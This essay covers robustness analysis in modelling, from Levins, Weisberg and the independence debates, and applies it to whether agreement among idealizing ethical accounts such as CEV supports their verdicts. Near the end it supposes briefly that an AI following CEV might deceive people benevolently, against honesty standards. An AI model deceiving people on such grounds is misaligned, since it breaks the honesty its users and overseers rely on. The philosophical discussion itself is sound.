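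Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models, "each with different simplifications but with a common biological assumption". If the models led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The lies are the simplifications, and they are not supposed to include the common assumption, which later writers call the core. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* compares the slogan to old advice for left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers to look for the points on which slanted reports agree. It adds that Levins was not offering a method that guarantees truth.

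His main example is the claim that a species in an uncertain environment will evolve a broad niche, often by containing several types of individual. His first model has two environments. If the environment changes over time, a population grows at the rate W₁ᵖW₂¹⁻ᵖ, where p is the share of the time spent in the first environment and W₁ and W₂ are the population's average fitness in each. Suppose 60% of years are wet, one type doubles in wet years and halves in dry ones, and a second type does the reverse. A population of the first type alone grows by a factor of 2⁰·⁶ × 0.5⁰·⁴, or about 1.15 a year. A population that is always half one type and half the other grows by a factor of 1.25 every year, so variety is better. But if wet and dry patches lie side by side and every individual meets both, the rate is pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂. The first type alone then grows by a factor of 1.4 and the mixture still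 by only 1.25, so it is better to specialize.

The second model replaces the two environments with a continuous range, gives the population a fixed total of fitness to spread over it, and leads to the same conclusion. But Levins noticed that both models determine which population would be best and leave out genetics, which might prevent a species from ever reaching that state. He therefore built a third model, with a single gene in two forms, and again found that uncertainty can favor variety. The third model added more than another model without genetics would have, because it varied an assumption the first two shared.

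### The objection that false models prove nothing

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized robustness analysis in 1993. They defined a robust theorem as a statement implied by every model in some set. If a scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, the statement must be true, but if she knows that all of them are false, or does not know whether any is true, their agreement does not establish it. For example, "the earth is a cube" and "the earth is a pyramid" both imply that the earth has corners, which is false. Yet scientists use robustness analysis precisely when all their models are idealized and therefore strictly false.

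Agreement between models would prove their shared conclusion if the models covered every possibility, since one of them would then have to be true, but no practical set of models does. A defender who relies instead on the models being independent has to say what independence means. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes Orzack and Sober's conclusion that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". Orzack and Sober also suspected Levins of proposing a way to confirm claims about nature without looking at any data.

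Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a useful model is partly true and partly false, so sorting whole models into true and false ones misses the point. Let C be the core that all the models share, V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that vary, and R the result. If C and V₁ together imply R, and C and V₂ together imply R, and so on, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or …) implies R.

Suppose several models share the assumptions C and all produce the result R. If their other assumptions cover every admissible alternative, one of those alternatives must hold, so C implies R by itself. If they don't, agreement across a wider range of alternatives still gives more confidence that C usually leads to R. Biologists use data to choose the shared assumptions and again to test their predictions.

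Part of the criticism still stands under this reply, because coverage still matters. But the models now only have to cover the plausible simplifications that someone could add to C, which is much easier than covering every possible model. The conclusion is also weaker, since the argument shows what follows from C but gives no reason to believe C.

### Predators, prey and a pesticide

The philosopher Michael Weisberg made that weaker conclusion explicit. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, starts with the simplest model of predators and their prey, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

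dV/dt = rV − aVP,

dP/dt = baVP − mP.

Here r is the rate at which the prey would grow without predators, a is the rate at which predators catch them, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall forever, but their averages over time are the values at which both equations equal zero:

average P = r/a, average V = m/(ab).

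A general pesticide kills both species, so Weisberg treats it as lowering r and raising m. The ratio of predators to prey, rb/m, therefore falls, which ecologists call the Volterra principle. With r = 1, a = 0.01, b = 0.1 and m = 0.5, there are on average 100 predators and 500 prey. If the pesticide changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.7, the averages become 80 predators and 700 prey. The number of prey rises, even though the pesticide kills them directly, because it also kills their predators.

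This might be an artifact of a crude model in which prey without predators would multiply without limit. Weisberg therefore adds a maximum K that the environment can support, which changes the first equation to

dV/dt = r(1 − V/K)V − aVP.

The average number of prey is still m/(ab), but the number of predators becomes (r/a)(1 − m/(abK)). With K = 2,000 and the other numbers as before, the two models compare as follows.

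| Model | Predators before and after | Prey before and after | Predators per prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on prey | 100, 80 | 500, 700 | 0.20, 0.11 |
| Limit of 2,000 prey | 75, 52 | 500, 700 | 0.15, 0.07 |

The first model's endless oscillations disappear in the second, so they were not robust. The effect of the pesticide remains in the second model, and also when Weisberg adds a limit on how many prey a predator can catch.

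He then looks for the shared feature of these models that produces the effect. In the first model, r appears only in the formula for predators and m only in the formula for prey. Adding K makes the number of predators depend on m as well, but the general pattern still holds. The robust theorem is that, other things being equal, if the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey, then a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators.

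To apply this conditional statement to an actual field of insects, one must know that the field has the structure described in the first half of the theorem and that nothing else there cancels the effect. Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that comparing models does not confirm the theorem. Confidence in it comes from the long record of successful work with such equations, which gives biologists reason to think that the mathematics can represent real populations.

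Weisberg goes further in one place, suggesting that if a sufficiently varied set of models all have the same structure, the real system very likely has it too. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, object that the models may share a structure only because someone chose a family of models that has it. For example, physicists could model weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface and vary the stiffness of the springs widely, but agreement among the results would give no reason to think that real surfaces are frictionless.

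Houkes and Vaesen's objection defeats Weisberg's suggestion, since nature had no part in choosing the models. They also claim that the family of models gains no credibility even if every member predicts something that physicists then observe. That seems too strong, because the observation supports this family if other families do not predict it, although the support comes from the observation and not from the agreement between the models.

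### Transport costs and the independence of lies

Economists also vary unrealistic assumptions. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend the practice, restating an account they first published in 2010. They distinguish a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causal mechanism that interests the economist, from its tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics manageable. A well-known result in geographical economics is that economic activity clusters in space when economies of scale are high, market power is strong and transport is cheap. Some models make the cost of transport proportional to distance. Others assume that part of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. The result holds on either assumption, so it does not seem to depend on the false details of either.

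The iceberg and linear assumptions both make transport more expensive over longer distances, which is realistic, so Kuorikoski and colleagues do not require them to differ in that respect. Only the false parts of the assumptions have to be independent, meaning that economists have no prior reason to expect them to distort the result in similar ways. The Volterra principle does well by this standard because other researchers have derived it from computer simulations that model individual animals and make quite different simplifications from the equations.

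Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that such models are rarely independent and that some false assumptions always remain untested. In a model of how forests change, for example, the ecologist Horn checked whether it mattered to assume that dead trees are replaced at once, but did not test other false assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that confidence comes in degrees, and that no representation could satisfy a demand for complete truth. They also count on rivalry among economists, who have an incentive to show that other people's results are fragile. But they concede that if a whole field rests on core assumptions that nobody questions, robustness analysis will not bring it closer to the actual causes.

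### A small gain in confidence

Margherita Harris objected in 2021 that the independence condition in the 2010 account is not credible. The condition required that deriving the result with one simplification not change how likely a modeller thinks she is to derive it with another. But both models contain the same core, so if she succeeds with the first, she should think she is more likely to succeed with the second.

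Lehtinen, one of the three who proposed the condition, conceded this in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* but argued that it does no harm. The method is meant to raise the modeller's confidence that the core is responsible for the result, and the first success makes the second more likely by raising that confidence. On this view, the method can work only if the condition fails.

An invented example shows both sides of the argument. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 40% chance that the core produces the result, and a 20% chance that it comes from a false simplification G that appears in all her models. In either case she will get the result whatever else she varies. There is a 40% chance that neither is responsible, and then each new simplification has one chance in four of giving the result by itself. Her probability of success with any one model is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.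 After one success, her probability of succeeding with a second model rises to 0.89, as Harris says it should. After n successes, the probability that the core is responsible is

0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25ⁿ).

The probability that the core is responsible for the agreement is 0.57 after one success and 0.64 after two, so Lehtinen is right that her confidence should grow. But it can never exceed two-thirds. The core and G predict the same agreement, so the core remains twice as likely as G to be responsible. To learn more, she would have to remove G from one of her models.

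Lehtinen distinguishes increasing confidence in a robust theorem from having high confidence in it. Showing that the result does not need a false assumption that might have been responsible for it is enough to increase confidence, though only a little if the modeller already thought that assumption irrelevant. High confidence requires what Lehtinen calls absolute independence, which means that every assumption in the family of models is either true or demonstrably unnecessary for the result. It would be absurd to require this for any increase in confidence, because every test except the last would then be worthless. But few families of models meet the requirement. Lehtinen accepts that agreement between global climate models, which contain many interconnected assumptions, is of somewhat questionable value.

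### What independence of evidence requires

Experiments can share assumptions too, and the consequences are easier to trace. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) discusses the mesosome, a supposed part of bacterial cells. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw mesosomes with both light and electron microscopes, after preserving the cells in several ways. They then purified the mesosomes and looked for their function. Most biologists later concluded that the structures were artifacts. The observations seemed diverse but relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

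A weakness shared by several lines of evidence does not make their conclusion false. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that passes hereditary traits between bacteria. Critics replied that all six depended on the same purification method, which might have left some protein in the DNA. The criticism was fair, although scientists now accept the conclusion.

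Stegenga and Menon show that pieces of evidence can fail to be independent even when they rely on different materials, instruments or theories, contrary to what many philosophers have assumed. In one of their examples, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer has left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the others. Each clue alone therefore makes it more likely that the murderer is from La Jolla, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together have a ratio of 0.5 and make it less likely. This happens even though the blood test and the examination of the hair share no doubtful assumption.

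Two favorable pieces of evidence always support a hypothesis more together than either does alone if they are conditionally independent, as the readings of two separate thermometers normally are. Two likelihood ratios of 1.5 would then combine to give 2.25. Scientists often find it hard to know whether this condition holds, but shared assumptions weaken the evidence only if they are doubtful. Two microscopes may both rely on the wave theory of light, for example, and this does no damage because the theory is practically certain.

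Stegenga and Menon limit their argument to evidence, and models differ from microscopes. What a biologist sees through a microscope can depend on whether mesosomes exist, but a set of equations has the same consequences whatever the world is like. Dethier argues that agreement between suitably varied models nevertheless confirms a hypothesis, just as agreement between experiments does. This is most plausible when scientists have tested the models separately against data, because each model then contains some information about the world.

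### Finding the assumptions that models share

According to Houkes and Vaesen, the philosopher James Woodward doubts that robustness analysis confirms anything, and sees little scientific use for it beyond revealing hidden assumptions that otherwise diverse models share, some of which scientists might then test. An example in Levins's original paper fits this view well. Two quite different models, one of a single species and one of many predators and prey, imply that species with a high natural growth rate r have smaller populations on average. Levins did not accept the result. He traced the agreement to an unintended feature of both models, in which a high r speeds up a population's crash when it is too large as well as its growth when it is small. Whether this happens in nature depends on how the species uses its resources.

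He also showed that a small change reverses the result. If outside predators remove a constant proportion p of the population, the single-species equation becomes

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px,

and the population settles at K(1 − p/r), provided r is greater than p. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5, so a higher growth rate now means a larger population. Agreement between the two models had been a reason to look for a common cause, and the cause turned out to be in the models.

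### How far a shared core limits the conclusion

Although the participants disagree about whether to call any of this confirmation, most of what they say fits a simple formula. The probability of a result R is

P(R) = P(C) × P(R given C) + P(not C) × P(R given not C).

Varying the simplifications around the core C can raise P(R given C) by showing that the result R does not depend on details known to be false. It leaves P(C) unchanged, and it gives no information about what happens if C is false, because every model assumes C. Suppose a scientist gives C a probability of 0.6 and thinks R has a 30% chance of being true if C is false. If agreement between models raises P(R given C) from 0.7 to its maximum of 1, the probability of R rises from 0.54 to 0.72. No further model with the same core can raise it above 0.72, and it will stay below that if the models also share a doubtful simplification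 like G. To raise it further, the scientist needs evidence for C itself or a model that yields R without assuming C.

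## The argument from shared premises to weak evidence

Rival ethical theories often appear to give the same advice, and people naturally find this reassuring. Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory*, ask why it should be, taking as their examples consequentialism, Kantianism, contractualism, common-sense morality and virtue ethics. The same question applies to accounts of idealized reflection, and shared premises suggest a skeptical answer. No published work seems to state the whole argument for that answer, so the following version combines points from the debates about common-mode failure, robustness and idealization:

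1. Several accounts of idealized reflection give the same verdict.
2. They share a premise.
3. Each of them needs that premise to reach the verdict.
4. The premise is open to doubt.
5. So their agreement supports the verdict only as far as the premise is already credible.

The conclusion is about evidence and does not imply that the verdict is false. If the premise is false, the accounts give no reason to accept the verdict, but there may be other reasons.

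The third step is the hardest to establish, because a particular verdict may not depend on every premise in an account. Suppose Firth's observer condemns a factory farm. She knows how much the pigs suffer and pictures their suffering vividly. If knowing the facts would have been enough for her to condemn the farm, the verdict does not depend on the premise about vividness, even though vividness is part of Firth's definition. A verdict depends on a premise only if the account would give a different verdict, or none, without it.

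The fifth step limits how much agreement can support a verdict, as a common core does for scientific models. Suppose someone gives a premise a probability of 0.9 and thinks the verdict has an even chance of being true if the premise is false. Agreement between accounts that need the premise can then raise the probability of the verdict to at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is a weak limit. If the accounts need four independent premises, each fairly probable at 0.8, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the limit falls to about 0.70.

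When everyone already accepts a verdict, agreement among the accounts tests the accounts rather than the verdict. All four presumably condemn torturing a child for fun, but nobody needs them to learn that this is wrong, and an account that permitted it would lose its credibility. Many theories could pass this test. Sobel reports that Enoch granted, for the sake of argument, that idealizing accounts get every case right, and replied that philosophers could in principle construct a great many theories that do. A theory therefore needs something else to recommend it.

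### Which accounts need which premises

The table states each premise at full strength. "Weaker form" means that an account needs only part of the premise. The entries are an interpretation of the definitions, since none of the philosophers who wrote the definitions classified the accounts this way.

| Premise | Ideal observer | Full information | Reflective equilibrium | CEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
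| Ideal attitudes are consistent | Needed | Weaker form: no cycles among the options at issue | Needed, together with mutual support | Weaker form: consistent where the AI acts |
| Complete and vivid information improves what people want for its own sake | Needed | Needed; weaker form for Brandt | Not needed | Weaker form, unless "knew more" includes knowing what experiences are like |
| The idealized person speaks for the actual one | Not needed | Needed; weaker form for Brandt | Weaker form: a person's own revisions keep their authority | Needed, with room for some exceptions |
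| Reflection gives everyone the same definite result | Weaker form: all observers react alike, but no process has to end | Weaker form: one result for each person | Weaker form: each person reaches an end state | Weaker form: people's wishes agree where the AI acts |

All four accounts require some consistency, but cruel preferences can be as consistent as kind ones, so this requirement alone cannot explain why the accounts would agree on a moral question. All four also rely on the premise about a definite result, but on different parts of it. So none of the four premises is likely to lead all four accounts to the same false verdict. The argument is more plausible for smaller groups, such as Firth's and Railton's accounts, which both rely on vividness.

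"Weaker form" can also be misleading, because a premise can be weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Brandt requires much less information than Sidgwick, but he wants the person to go over it repeatedly and as vividly as possible. If vividness distorts people's desires, this may be at least as much of a problem for Brandt's account as for Sidgwick's.

All four accounts also assume that what people would think under better conditions matters to the question at hand, and they all start from human psychology. The table leaves out both of these shared features. Most people feel more for a seal pup than for a crab, and this might remain true however much they learned about both. All four accounts could then favor seals because of how human sympathy works, even if crabs suffered as much.

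### Alfred's robot

In one case from the debate about idealization, Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy, so he takes it to the park. Doggo is really a simple robot made by mischievous aliens and has no conscious experiences. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in the way he does.

The four accounts can agree that Alfred has no reason to go to the park for Doggo's sake. Firth's observer knows that Doggo cannot enjoy the trip. An informed Alfred would not want to go for Doggo's sake. If Alfred believes he owes Doggo an outing, he would drop this judgment during reflection once he learned what Doggo was. CEV would treat his mistake like Fred's about which box held the diamond.

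A theory that only removes mistakes about means gives the same verdict. Alfred wants to make a conscious animal happy, and walking a robot is not a way to do that. Sobel describes one such theory, by the philosopher Donald Hubin, which gives authority to what people actually want for its own sake. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake.

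The "Simple" desire theory that Murphy sets out gives the same result about Alfred, even though on this theory a person's well-being does not depend on what she would want in any hypothetical situation. Alfred actually wants Doggo to be happy. Doggo cannot be happy, so the trip does not fulfil Alfred's desire, whatever he would have wanted if he had known the truth.

The argument's third step fails if the shared premise is that idealized attitudes have authority, because the verdict on Alfred doesn't depend on that premise. The verdict does depend on the factual claim that Doggo has no experiences, which someone might check by examining how the aliens built Doggo. The verdict is about as credible as that claim, and agreement between the four accounts adds almost nothing to its credibility.

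The exact wording of the verdict matters because Alfred, after learning the truth, might still love Doggo as people love an old car, and keep taking it to the park because he enjoys its company. He would then have a reason to go, though not for Doggo's sake.

Hubin's theory also assumes that some desires have authority and others do not. Enoch objects that Hubin, like the idealizers, must give a reason for this choice. Sobel thinks this shows that Enoch objects to singling out any desires at all, including those a person wants satisfied for their own sake. Hubin and the idealizers therefore share an assumption when they agree about Alfred, but their agreement does show that the verdict does not depend on changing what Alfred ultimately wants.

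### Harriet's wish about her co-worker

In another case from the same debate, Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she did not have it. Suppose all the accounts gave her desire no weight. A theory that only corrects mistakes about means could not explain this verdict, because Harriet may know how to make her co-worker suffer. The accounts could explain it, but for different reasons, and some of those reasons would no longer apply if she were content to be cruel.

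| Account | Why Harriet's desire might get no weight | If she were content with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | The observer holds no grudges against individuals | It still gets no weight |
| Brandt's therapy | Repeated exposure to the facts may extinguish it | It counts as rational if it survives |
| Railton's advice model | Her informed self may want her to be rid of it | Her informed self may approve of it |
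| Reflective equilibrium | The principles she accepts may condemn it | The result depends on her judgments about cruelty |
| CEV | She wishes to be a person without it | It may remain part of her volition, though other people's wishes would oppose it |

Firth excludes Harriet's grudge by stipulation and needs no further fact about her or her co-worker. But the stipulation covers only attitudes to particular people. A woman who wanted everyone to suffer, without singling anyone out, would be disinterested and dispassionate in Firth's sense. To exclude her, Firth would have to rely on the requirement that the observer is otherwise a normal human being.

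CEV seems to impose less on Harriet because it uses her own wish to be different. But her cruel desire and her wish to be rid of it are both desires, and giving the wish priority requires a further judgment. A man might love dancing but wish he did not, because his parents taught him that dancing is shameful. A rule that always gives priority to wishes about desires would remove his love of dancing along with Harriet's cruelty. Anyone who finds only Harriet's result satisfactory is relying on a prior view that cruelty is bad and dancing is harmless.

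If a philosopher includes a trait in the ideal because it removes malice, the ideal person's rejection of malice only repeats the philosopher's opinion. Two philosophers who did this separately would agree, but their agreement would be evidence about what philosophers think of malice. To defend idealizers against the charge of rigging their accounts, Sobel points out how hard it is to know what a fully informed person would want. This defends the requirement of information but not the requirement of dispassion, because anyone can predict that an observer without grudges will not share Harriet's.

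Objections can also make rival theories agree. *Looking back and ahead* mentions W. D. Ross, who introduced prima facie duties in 1930 because he could not accept that people should keep a promise however horrendous the consequences. More important considerations can override these duties. Ross's theory therefore agrees with consequentialism about disastrous promises, but he adjusted it to give that result. *Looking back and ahead* grants that a general claim about theories changing in this way would need support from historical studies. The same caution applies to the accounts of idealization, but where there is evidence that someone chose a definition to secure a verdict, the definition gives that verdict no new support.

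### Agreement without an independent truth

Enoch's challenge to idealization in "Why Idealize?" (2005) also raises doubt about whether agreement could be evidence at all. If a watch's reading determined the time, four watches with the same reading would not be four pieces of evidence about something else. Likewise, if idealized wishes make things good, as a constitutive account holds, there may be no further truth for the wishes to indicate.

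One reply appeals to ordinary practice. Someone unsure whether to take a job abroad tries to imagine living there, and thinks this improves her judgment. David Lewis suggested that an idealizing theory could rest on this practice. According to Sobel, Enoch answers that the practice makes sense because people implicitly believe, perhaps falsely, in independent facts about value, and think that imagination helps to track them.

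Enoch's answer also applies to agreement. People may find it impressive that four accounts agree because they picture four instruments pointed at one object. A theorist who denies that the object exists needs a different reason to be impressed. But Enoch concedes that his argument does not defeat theories that openly revise ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel points out that many idealizers offer their theories as revisions of this kind. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* replies to Sobel's defense and returns to the way idealizers count only some of people's responses.

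Whether the challenge succeeds depends on what the agreement is supposed to indicate. There are at least three possibilities:

- The verdict is a moral truth that does not depend on anyone's attitudes.
- One of the accounts specifies the right ideal, and its verdict is therefore correct.
- People have correctly worked out what a given account implies.

Agreement can be evidence of an independent moral truth only if such truths exist and idealized attitudes respond to them. Michael Smith has argued that convergence in people's moral views is best explained by their ability to come to know moral facts that exist independently of their minds. But views may also converge because of conquest, trade or imitation, so anyone making this argument must show how the convergence came about. Idealized people have no history to examine, so someone would have to show from the definitions that the ideal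 conditions make people sensitive to moral facts.

Agreement can make it unnecessary to choose between specifications, though it does not show which one is right, since every account that gives the verdict fits it equally well. Suppose at most one of several constitutive accounts is correct, and someone gives four of them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. If all four imply a verdict, its probability is at least 0.75, the sum of these, because the verdict is correct if any of the four accounts is. The accounts need not be independent for this to hold.

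The gain is much smaller than from independent witnesses. Each witness multiplies the odds, but each further account adds only its own probability. If someone thinks a fifth account has a 2% chance of being right, its agreement adds two percentage points to the guaranteed minimum. The sum also cannot exceed the probability of any premise that all the accounts need. If they share a premise with a probability of 0.6, their probabilities cannot add up to 0.75, so the argument from shared premises still limits the support. (The calculation also requires the accounts to answer the same question. Firth's concerns right and wrong and Railton's concerns one person's good, so both could be correct, and a verdict about one is a verdict about the other only with the help of a further theory.)

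Of the three things agreement might indicate, correct computation is the easiest to defend. Even if an ideal observer's reaction makes an act wrong, people can be mistaken about how she would react. Her reaction does not depend on their guesses, so agreement among them is ordinary evidence that they have worked it out correctly. They may still share a mistake, for example if they all imagine an observer with the manners of their own country. Kazeev and Phan note that developers can already check an AI's accuracy and competence against external facts but cannot check CEV's output in this way.

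Someone might accept that there is no independent truth and still argue that people should hope for convergence, but part of this argument fails for a person who already has firm values. The argument is that if different ways of reflecting would all lead to the same values, a person who keeps her present ones may miss something important, and if they would not, no outcome is better than any other and she loses nothing by deferring. But an altruist who defers to a procedure that makes her an egoist does lose something she cares about now. Even if every procedure led a man to tyranny, he could treat this as a disturbing fact about himself and refuse to follow his idealized selves.

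### True premises and premises about the word "ideal"

A defender of the accounts may reply that the shared premises are true. The argument allows for this, because agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence only to the extent that the premise it depends on is doubtful. Almost everyone accepts that people should correct false beliefs about what they want, so agreement that depends only on this premise loses almost none of its strength as evidence.

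The defender needs an argument for a bolder premise. One option is to draw on fields in which people can check their answers. For instance, simple theories have often turned out to be true in science, so perhaps a person seeking reflective equilibrium should prefer simple moral principles. But the success of simple theories in physics is a reason to expect simple physical truths. If reflection creates moral truths, it is unclear why that success should affect how people reflect. Even if reflection discovers them, the argument requires that they resemble physical truths in the relevant way.

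The defender might instead say that the premises are part of what "ideal" means. On this view, it makes no more sense to doubt that an ideal observer is well informed than to doubt that a bachelor is unmarried. But suppose a doctor defines an ideal diet as one without any fat. A patient still has to ask whether the ideal diet is good for her. Likewise, even if ideal observers are dispassionate by definition, we still have to ask whether anyone should care how dispassionate observers react.

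Baumberger and Brun show how the doubt can shift to a different question in the case of reflective equilibrium. They require a position to be coherent, to be stable between the conservative pull of a person's initial commitments and the progressive pull of the aims of inquiry, and to include enough commitments that are independently credible. The last condition means that nobody in reflective equilibrium has beliefs that rest on coherence alone. But someone who has made all her beliefs fit together now has to ask whether she is in reflective equilibrium, and she can't tell without knowing whether enough of those beliefs are independently credible.

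### Partial dependence

In the numbered argument, accounts either share a premise or don't, but the table contains many partial cases. Uppsala University's project *Hidden Convergence in Ethics* addresses a similar problem. It investigates whether the most modern versions of consequentialism, contractualism, deontology and virtue theory are becoming more alike, and one of its tasks is to develop criteria for how similar two theories are.

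A general measure of similarity would help, but it could not determine how strongly a particular agreement supports a particular verdict. Two accounts might share nine premises that have no effect on the verdict and differ only on the tenth, which decides it. They would look very similar but reach the verdict by separate routes. Two accounts might also differ on nine premises but both rely on the tenth for everything that affects the verdict.

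It is better to ask, for each verdict, how likely each account would be to reach it without the shared premise. Suppose someone estimates that without vividness, Firth's observer and Railton's informed self would each have a 10% chance of condemning animal farming, while a particular person in wide reflective equilibrium would have a 90% chance. The agreement between Firth's and Railton's accounts then depends heavily on vividness, but the support from wide reflective equilibrium barely does. Because dependence comes in degrees, the shared premise limits only the part of the support that depends on it, which weakens the argument's conclusion without refuting it.

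### Whether the argument proves too much

Physicists, historians and judges all rely on logic, memory and perception. If shared premises make agreement weak evidence, their agreement seems to be weak evidence too, and an argument that undermines all inquiry probably contains a mistake.

*Ideal Disagreement* (2010) concludes that assumptions of this kind should not bother us too much, because everyone inevitably relies on them. It considers a coherent worldview that we reject but cannot argue against without begging the question. Any defense of our own worldview will draw on assumptions within it, so the defense cannot satisfy someone who holds the other one.

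That seems right as a defense of relying on assumptions one cannot prove, but it does not justify counting the same assumptions several times. A student who finds a date in four copies of one encyclopedia may be entitled to believe it, but she has no more evidence than one copy would give her. Similarly, someone who trusts vivid imagination may accept what Firth's observer would say without treating the agreement of Railton's informed self as separate confirmation.

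Doubts about logic or memory in general also differ from doubts about vividness. If nobody's memory were reliable, every method of finding out about the past would be unreliable, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer one method over another. We also have no practical way to do without memory and compare the results. But philosophers can describe accounts that don't require vividness and debate whether they are better. Step 4 should therefore cover only premises that someone has a particular reason to doubt.

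The argument still applies beyond idealization. It probably weakens the evidence from some of the agreement that Kappel and colleagues ask about, since consequentialists and Kantians often test their theories against the same intuitions about cases. This seems acceptable. If both theories condemn pushing a man off a bridge because their defenders revised them to fit the intuition that it is wrong, most of the evidence comes from that intuition, and the theories add little.

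### Dropping one premise at a time

The argument suggests a way to test an agreement before relying on it:

1. State the verdict and list the accounts that give it.
2. Remove one premise from every account that contains it, and ask which accounts still give the verdict.
3. Where the premise has an opposite, put the opposite in its place and ask again.
4. Add accounts that do not idealize at all.
5. Repeat the test with combinations of premises.

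Suppose all four accounts condemned raising animals for food. One could then let the observer and the informed self know everything about slaughterhouses without picturing them. If they no longer condemned farming, the verdict would depend on vividness. One could also have them picture a farmer's livelihood and a family's dinner in detail but know the slaughterhouse only from statistics. If they now approved of farming, it would seem that whatever they pictured most vividly had controlled their reaction. If they condemned farming every time, the facts alone would be enough to support the verdict.

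The other premises call for different changes. To test whether the idealized person must speak for the actual one, one could replace each person's informed self with an informed stranger. If the advice stayed the same, that premise would not matter for this verdict. To test the premise that reflection has a definite result, one could let people meet the arguments in a different order, or change how they weigh simplicity against fit. The trolley example is a small test of this kind, done on paper, and changing the weights there reversed the verdict. Consistency is harder to remove because reflective equilibrium requires it. The best available comparison is with another account that tolerates some conflict, such as Brandt's.

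Combinations of premises matter because one premise can hide the effect of another. An informed self might condemn farming both because of what she pictures and because she has become more sympathetic. Removing either factor alone would leave her verdict unchanged, but removing both would reverse it. With four premises, each either present or absent, every account has 16 versions. The four accounts have 64 in all, although some of these would make little sense.

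Nobody can compute what most of these versions would imply, so the results would be estimates. The people making the estimates could share a bias, so it would help if some of them did not already oppose farming.

Accounts without idealization test the assumption missing from the table. One such account, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), rejects the picture behind CEV, in which humanity has a hidden goal that an AI must help it discover and achieve. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's rational arguments, stop imposing their moralities on each other, and turn out to share one extrapolated volition. The paper also points out that people feel violations of the more contingent parts of their morality as strongly as violations of the moral core that philosophers often suggest different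 cultures share.

A theory that took its standards entirely from a community's actual norms would, in most countries today, allow people to raise animals for food, so it would disagree with the imagined condemnation by all four accounts. This disagreement would not show that the condemnation was wrong, because the purpose of idealizing is to correct prevailing attitudes. But the case against farming would then depend on the claim that idealized attitudes have the authority to correct actual ones. Agreement between the four accounts could not support that claim, since all of them assume it.

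Deception is a different case, because Kazeev and Phan's standards of honesty apply whatever idealized people would want. If extrapolated humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, an AI that followed CEV would deceive in a way those standards forbid. If CEV and the standards both ruled out a particular lie, that verdict would not depend on giving idealized wishes the final say. The agreement could still come partly from a shared source, since Kazeev and Phan defend honesty as a precondition for achieving almost any goal, and extrapolated people might oppose the lie for the same reason.
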